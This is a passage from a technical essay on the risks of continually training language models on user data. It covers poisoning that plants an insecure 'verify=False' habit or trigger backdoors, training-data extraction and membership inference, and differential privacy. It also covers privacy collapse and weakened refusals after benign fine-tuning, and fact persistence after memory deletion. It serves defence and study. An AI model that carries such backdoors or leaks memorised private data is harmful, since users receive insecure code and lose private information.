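Cursor's evaluation gate can stop a checkpoint that has become worse at programming in general, but the attacks described here leave general ability almost unchanged. When Hillel and colleagues planted false facts directly, the model scored 62.9% on a short test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2% before. To catch such attacks, a gate would have to test for the particular harm, for example by asking for programs that connect to many different services and checking whether they verify the server. This test could find the implanted `verify=False` habit, which needs no trigger, but it would probably miss a backdoor because the test prompts would be unlikely to contain its trigger.

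Frequent releases can also let small losses accumulate, because each one may be too small to fail a checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint passes if it scores no more than 0.1 points below its predecessor. At one checkpoint every five hours, a month has 144, and the permitted losses could add up to more than 14 points. A company can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one. Monitoring after release is still necessary, and it revealed Composer's needless questions.

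Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A five-hour cycle leaves the defender little time to use this advantage. A company could still release quickly and run a slower inspection in parallel, if it can roll back what it has released.

Some checks don't depend on the model. A scanner can search finished code for `verify=False` and warn the user. It finds only known flaws, but an attacker cannot weaken it by rating answers.

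### Going back to an older version

As with OpenClaw-RL, a company that discovers an attack can restore earlier weights, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. The company must also know when the poisoning started, which is difficult if it was gradual. If it restores too recent a version, part of the attack remains.

If the company restores old weights but trains the next update on the same logs, it trains the attack back in. To prevent this, it has to remove the attacker's sessions, and perhaps also honest users' sessions with the poisoned model. Users who kept the model's insecure code without noticing the flaw would have generated positive rewards for it, and those rewards come from real customers and show no sign of manipulation.

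The other option is to continue training on clean data and let the behaviour fade. In Souly and colleagues' tests on Pythia, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples, for reasons they could not explain. A company that did this would still be serving a model with the backdoor in the meantime, with no reliable estimate of when the backdoor would be gone.

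None of these repairs fixes code that people have already accepted. A user who took a script with `verify=False` from a poisoned checkpoint still has that script after the company restores the old weights, and the company may need its session records to find out whom to warn.

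## What fine-tuning on user data does to privacy and safety training

An attacker can corrupt a shared model with false ratings, but training on user data can also do harm when every user is honest. The model may memorise a customer's phone number and later repeat it to a stranger. It may also become more likely to leak private facts that were never in its training data, such as a diagnosis that the agent's program has placed in the prompt. Adding noise during training can prevent memorisation but reduces accuracy, and it isn't designed to prevent leaks of facts from outside the training data. Training on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

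### How attackers recover training text

Training makes a language model better at continuing the texts it has seen, and data extraction exploits this. The attacker types the beginning of a document and checks whether the model completes it with the original words. If he doesn't know how any of the documents begin, he can have the model generate thousands of texts and then look for the ones it has probably memorised. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) looks for memorised texts using membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in the training data.

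Membership inference usually relies on the loss, which tends to be lower for texts the model has trained on. Common phrases also have a low loss, however, in any model. An attacker who has the original model can correct for this by computing

score(x) = loss of the original model on x − loss of the fine-tuned model on x.

A stock phrase scores close to zero because both models predict it well, while a text from the fine-tuning data scores higher. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested 15 membership attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA, including five that use the original model in this way. It reports an AUC of 0.775 under conservative training settings. The AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random training example above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the training data came from an addiction clinic, learning that someone's record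 was in it reveals that they were a patient.

Researchers have studied extracting training data from models since 2019, when they planted made-up secrets (canaries) in training data and tried to recover them. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered real training text from a language model, including personal information. Research from 2022 found that repeated examples are more likely to leak and that removing duplicates reduces the risk, according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes later attacks on commercial models, including prompts that occasionally made the models output memorised text and experiments in which further fine-tuning undid the safety training that had kept them from reciting it.

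### How many repetitions it takes

He et al. (2024) warned of leaks from fine-tuned agents but did not measure the risk. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured how often a private value must appear in the fine-tuning data before an attacker can recover it.

The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA on 75,000 ordinary examples. The tasks were sorting news by topic, judging how two sentences relate, and listing the personal data in a text. The researchers added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training set, each preceded by its original context. Each value appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, and the models trained on the whole set three times. The simulated attacker knew the text before each value and could query the finished model, but could not see its weights. Other attacks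 on fine-tuned models often require both the original and the fine-tuned weights to be public, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025).

The models differed widely in how much they revealed. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the values that had appeared five times, 64.4% of those that had appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that had appeared twenty times. Gemma 2 2B revealed 46.9% of the values that had appeared five times. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none of the values that had appeared up to ten times, but 61.7% of those that had appeared fifty times. VaultGemma 1B, which Google had pretrained with a privacy method, still revealed 45.8% of the values that had appeared fifty times, so private pretraining did not protect the data added later.

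Each group contained different values, and some might have been easier to memorise than others, so Noor and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 values at every frequency. The model revealed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after fifty.

These rates may overstate the danger from ordinary chat logs. In the added examples, the model had to complete a missing private field, and the attacker asked the same question in the same format. A stranger who only roughly knew the context might recover less. But a user's phone number may appear in the signature of every email they send, so an agent's history can easily contain it fifty times.

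A company cannot rely on membership tests to find the values at risk, so an audit has to include attempts to extract the data. When Noor and colleagues used a recent membership attack to predict which training values they could extract, the AUC was only 0.544. The plain loss did somewhat better, at 0.691.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result. Let M be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

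Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) bounds the factor by which one example can change the probability of an outcome, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both were zero, the trained model could not depend on the example.

Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the attacker wants, although the factor it allows, e^5 or about 148, is large. Suppose that a model trained without a certain record would give a particular phone number once in 10 million tries. After training with the record, the probability could be at most 148 in 10 million plus the allowance of 100 in 10 million, or about one in 40,000, which is still a poor chance for someone trying to extract the number. In membership inference, the attacker only has to work out whether a record is in the data. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out thinking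 this is 50% likely could, in the worst case, become 148/149, or 99.3%, certain.

The usual training method is DP-SGD. At each training step, it clips each example's gradient (the change it would make to the weights) to a maximum size, then adds enough random noise to hide any single example's effect. In Noor and colleagues' tests, clipping without noise sometimes delayed leaks, but Llama still revealed every value that had appeared 50 times, and Gemma 3 leaked more than it had without clipping. With DP-SGD, they recovered no values from any model in 9,600 attempts. Sampling ten answers to each question didn't help the attacker either.

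The protection cost a lot of accuracy:

| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, DP-SGD | Sentence pairs, ordinary training | Sentence pairs, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's score was no better than guessing. Larger models might lose less, as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did here, but one model is weak evidence.

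### Protecting one example or one user

The formal guarantee in this experiment covers one example, while the values most at risk appeared in many. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, give the general conversion for a fact that appears in k records. It replaces ε with kε and δ with

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With Noor and colleagues' settings, the allowance rises from 0.00001 for one record to 0.0015 for two and 0.22 for three. For four it is about 33, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound no longer provides any guarantee. A tighter calculation might preserve some guarantee, but the absence of leaks at 50 repetitions is mainly an experimental result, and a better attack could still succeed.

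A company can instead protect all of a user's data as a unit. It combines the user's examples into one update to the model, clips that update to a maximum size, and adds noise to hide it. The guarantee then covers the difference between training with and without everything the user contributed. This suits a model shared by many users, because the habits they have in common still appear in the data when one user is removed.

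Differential privacy doesn't suit a separate adapter for each user, because each adapter is trained on only one person's data. Training that hid that person's entire history would have to produce much the same adapter whatever they had written, so the adapter would learn nothing about them. A company could protect a smaller unit, such as one fact or one week, but accuracy falls as the unit grows. Lin and colleagues tested this with a small model that predicted preferences from 24 invented profiles. At ε = 16, the model was 79.1% accurate when training protected one preference label, but only 57.2% accurate when it protected any 16 labels together, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

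### Privacy collapse after harmless training

In an example from *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026), a bank manager asks an agent to send his son some ideas about savings for a school project. The agent looks through the manager's notes and finds a customer's name and balance. The original GPT-4.1 decides not to reveal the balance to the son, but a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on emotional conversations decides to reveal it. The fine-tuned model had become worse at respecting contextual privacy. It had not memorised anything about the customer, because she was not in the training data.

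In their January 2026 study, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data that contained no obvious privacy violations. They used two tests:

- PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios in which an agent has already used some tools and seen private information. The model must say whether it is acceptable to include that information in its next message.
- CIMemories gives the model a fictional user's stored memories and asks it to write something, such as a message to a team leader. Another model judges whether the text reveals anything inappropriate. Goel and colleagues used 100 of its scenarios.

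For the main experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two answers. In the control version, the assistant keeps to the request and asks before using other sources. In the "helpful" version, it uses whatever information it can reach. For example, when a user asks about their last appointment, the control assistant gives the date, and the helpful one adds articles about the user's back pain. Goel and colleagues trained one copy of each model on each version and measured the share of correct answers on PrivacyLens:

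| Model | Before training | After helpful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The helpful data did far more damage, but the control data also harmed some models. Goel and colleagues write that control models lost less than 1.5%, although their results show that three of the six lost 10 to 16 percentage points.

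The largest drops are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. First, the instructions for generating the helpful answers called for responses that cross boundaries while seeming useful, so the models were trained on something close to the behaviour that the test penalised. Second, PrivacyLens reduced each decision to a yes-or-no question to which the right answer was to withhold, so a model that had only become more likely to say yes would fail. On CIMemories, where the models wrote actual messages, the average loss was about 15%. In one message, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mentioned the user's "licensing situation" to a team leader, although the suspension of the user's professional licence was private. Most of the leaks that Goel and colleagues classified for this model were details from earlier sessions that the task did not need, especially home addresses.

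Existing datasets are a better test of harmless training. Goel and colleagues used 3,000 examples from each of several, and give these relative losses on PrivacyLens:

| Training data | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 20.4% | 24.3% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | 22.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details added | 24.2% | 28.5% |
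| Customer support | 18.9% | 17.1% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 18.8% | 20.2% |

A relative loss of 24.3% would lower GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 84% to about 64%. The added personal details were irrelevant to the conversations, and no answer misused them. The code examples involved no people. Goel and colleagues suspect that a model trained to print every variable learns to treat any information available to it as fit to share. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect, since training on GSM8K arithmetic problems caused no measurable loss.

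When Goel and colleagues put 32 to 256 examples of overly proactive help into the prompt and left the weights unchanged, neither test showed a significant decline. This may be the most useful comparison for anyone choosing between prompts and training.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

On standard tests, the models trained on emotional conversations and customer support kept or improved their general knowledge, and their scores on AgentHarm, a safety test for agents, changed by at most 2%. But AgentHarm consists of openly malicious tasks. A model can refuse all of them and still put a home address in a message to a colleague, because the request is legitimate and only the address should be left out.

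Even a privacy test could miss the problem. Goel and colleagues trained four models to give the helpful kind of answer when a trigger word came first and the control kind otherwise. The models behaved normally on requests without the trigger but leaked more when it was present. An attacker who could supply training data might plant such a backdoor without including any stolen secrets.

Goel and colleagues compared the internal states of Llama 3 8B before and after training on the helpful data. They converted the state at each layer into probabilities of sharing and withholding information, averaged over 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. In the original model, the two probabilities were similar in the early layers, then withholding became much more likely near the end. This shift did not occur in the fine-tuned model, which ended with a higher probability of sharing.

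They also computed a privacy direction for each layer by contrasting answers that protected information with answers that leaked it, much as Huo and colleagues computed a refusal direction. They then compared the directions before and after training by cosine similarity, where 1 means unchanged and −1 means reversed. Directions for common-sense questions hardly changed. For the privacy directions, similarity fell in the late layers, reaching −0.75 in the last. This fits the test scores, but it comes from one model trained on the deliberately boundary-crossing answers, so it doesn't show that training on emotional conversations or code damages the same layers.

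Goel and colleagues used the privacy direction to filter training data, scoring every example by how far it pushed the activations along that direction. The worst examples tended to be personal accounts of feelings with sympathetic replies from the assistant, and the best were brisk, impersonal exchanges. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional conversations cut GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 20.4% to 11.1%. They don't report the effect of removing a random tenth. Mixing in control answers also helped, though a half-and-half mixture still left GPT-4o mini with a loss of 65%.

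Such a filter would be awkward for a company that trains on its users' conversations. People tell a personal agent about their worries and their families, and the agent may learn the most about them from those conversations.

### Why noise in training doesn't prevent it

Differential privacy limits how much including or excluding one training example can affect the trained model. In the bank case, the customer's balance was in the manager's notes and never in the training data, so the guarantee would hold even if the agent revealed it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) demonstrates the same limit with a different attack. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with DP-SGD, then used the model's internal activations to identify 1,500 new prompts. They matched all of them at each ε tested (2, 4 and 8).

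Differential privacy also allows a model to learn what many examples have in common. If thousands of conversations reward the model for using every available detail, removing one changes almost nothing, so the model may learn the habit without breaking the privacy guarantee. The noise that DP-SGD adds might slow this learning along with everything else, but Goel and colleagues did not train with DP-SGD, so the size of any slowdown is unknown.

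The two kinds of privacy also require different decisions. Contextual privacy, which is based on the theory of contextual integrity, depends on whether a flow of information is appropriate for its sender, recipient and purpose. Differential privacy limits how much a flow reveals about an individual, whether or not the flow is appropriate. *PIMENTO* (2026), a system for querying private text, therefore applies both. It uses written norms to decide what a query may access and adds noise to limit what the answer reveals.

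### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models. One pass through Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, substantially raised the harmfulness of their responses to dangerous requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness reached 0.300 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.204 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.224 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 50 times the one Noor and colleagues used, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

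Even narrow data can weaken safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. Goel and colleagues found that training on the same problems left contextual privacy intact. They used different models, but the contrast suggests that a dataset can be safe for one kind of behaviour and risky for another. The largest reported effect is in models that process sound. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The training recordings were harmless, but the researchers chose them for their similarity to harmful ones, so this result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

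Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. Goel and colleagues' models became worse at privacy, but their AgentHarm scores barely moved. This could be because the models were trained for a single pass, because they were trained with OpenAI's default settings, or because AgentHarm tests explicit misuse in agent tasks, while the Dolly experiment measured direct answers to harmful questions. Pruning certain weights before fine-tuning can also protect refusals. When the Dolly researchers did this, Llama's harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.036 instead of 0.300, although the largest Qwen model still reached 0.153.

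A company that trains one shared model can test each new checkpoint for leaks of private data and for refusal of harmful requests. If it trains a separate adapter for each of a million users, it has a million slightly different models to test. Storing memories as text avoids this problem, though true memories in a prompt can also make a model more willing to help with a harmful request.

### When one fact reaches several stores

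Many agents combine the methods, and a private fact can then move between them. In a November 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues review self-evolving personal agents, which serve one user and update their prompts, memories, weights or skills from experience. They describe a scheduling agent that remembers a medical restriction and uses it to propose an appointment. The cloud provider may see the agent look up a memory, the booking service sees the chosen time, and a summary may carry the restriction into a later session. If the agent also revises its standing instructions or trains on the exchange, the fact could also leak through those instructions or the model's weights.

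Protecting one store does not protect the rest. Suppose a company trains a user's adapter with differential privacy while the agent writes a summary of the same conversations. The guarantee covers only the adapter, so the summary may still state the restriction in plain words. If both stores have a guarantee, someone who sees the output of both can combine them, so the bounds add. Two releases with ε = 2 each give a joint bound of ε = 4 for the same fact.

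The agent's actions are harder still to protect. Imagine two versions of a user's history, one of which includes the fact that evening appointments are unsuitable. With that fact, the agent never books an evening. If its bookings were differentially private, the probability of an evening booking without the fact could be at most

e^ε × 0 + δ = δ.

The agent would therefore almost never book evenings for a user who was free then. The agent can't make full use of the fact without letting the booking service learn something about it. Whether that is acceptable depends on who receives the booking and why, and contextual privacy is meant to settle such questions.

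Lin and colleagues also discuss AfterDeleteBench, which measured how often a fact survives the deletion of its original entry, using 200 pairs of invented user profiles. After the deletion, the test could still reconstruct the fact in 73.5% of cases, and the agent saved it again just as often. In 51% of cases the fact later became active again. Blocking the literal text from new memories stopped the agent from saving the fact again but not from using it. All three rates fell to zero once the test removed or rebuilt every memory recorded as derived from the original entry. Because the model's weights stayed fixed, the test did not cover facts that have also reached an adapter, where deletion usually means retraining.

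In one experiment, Lin and colleagues hid half of the record that such a cleanup relies on. The search missed 36.9% of the derived memories when the hidden links were scattered at random, and 79.0% when they formed continuous gaps, as they might if logging had failed for a while. Thorough deletion can also remove too much. In another test, the agent had merged its notes so heavily that deleting everything connected to one fact erased the entire original store, including unrelated facts that the user wanted it to keep.
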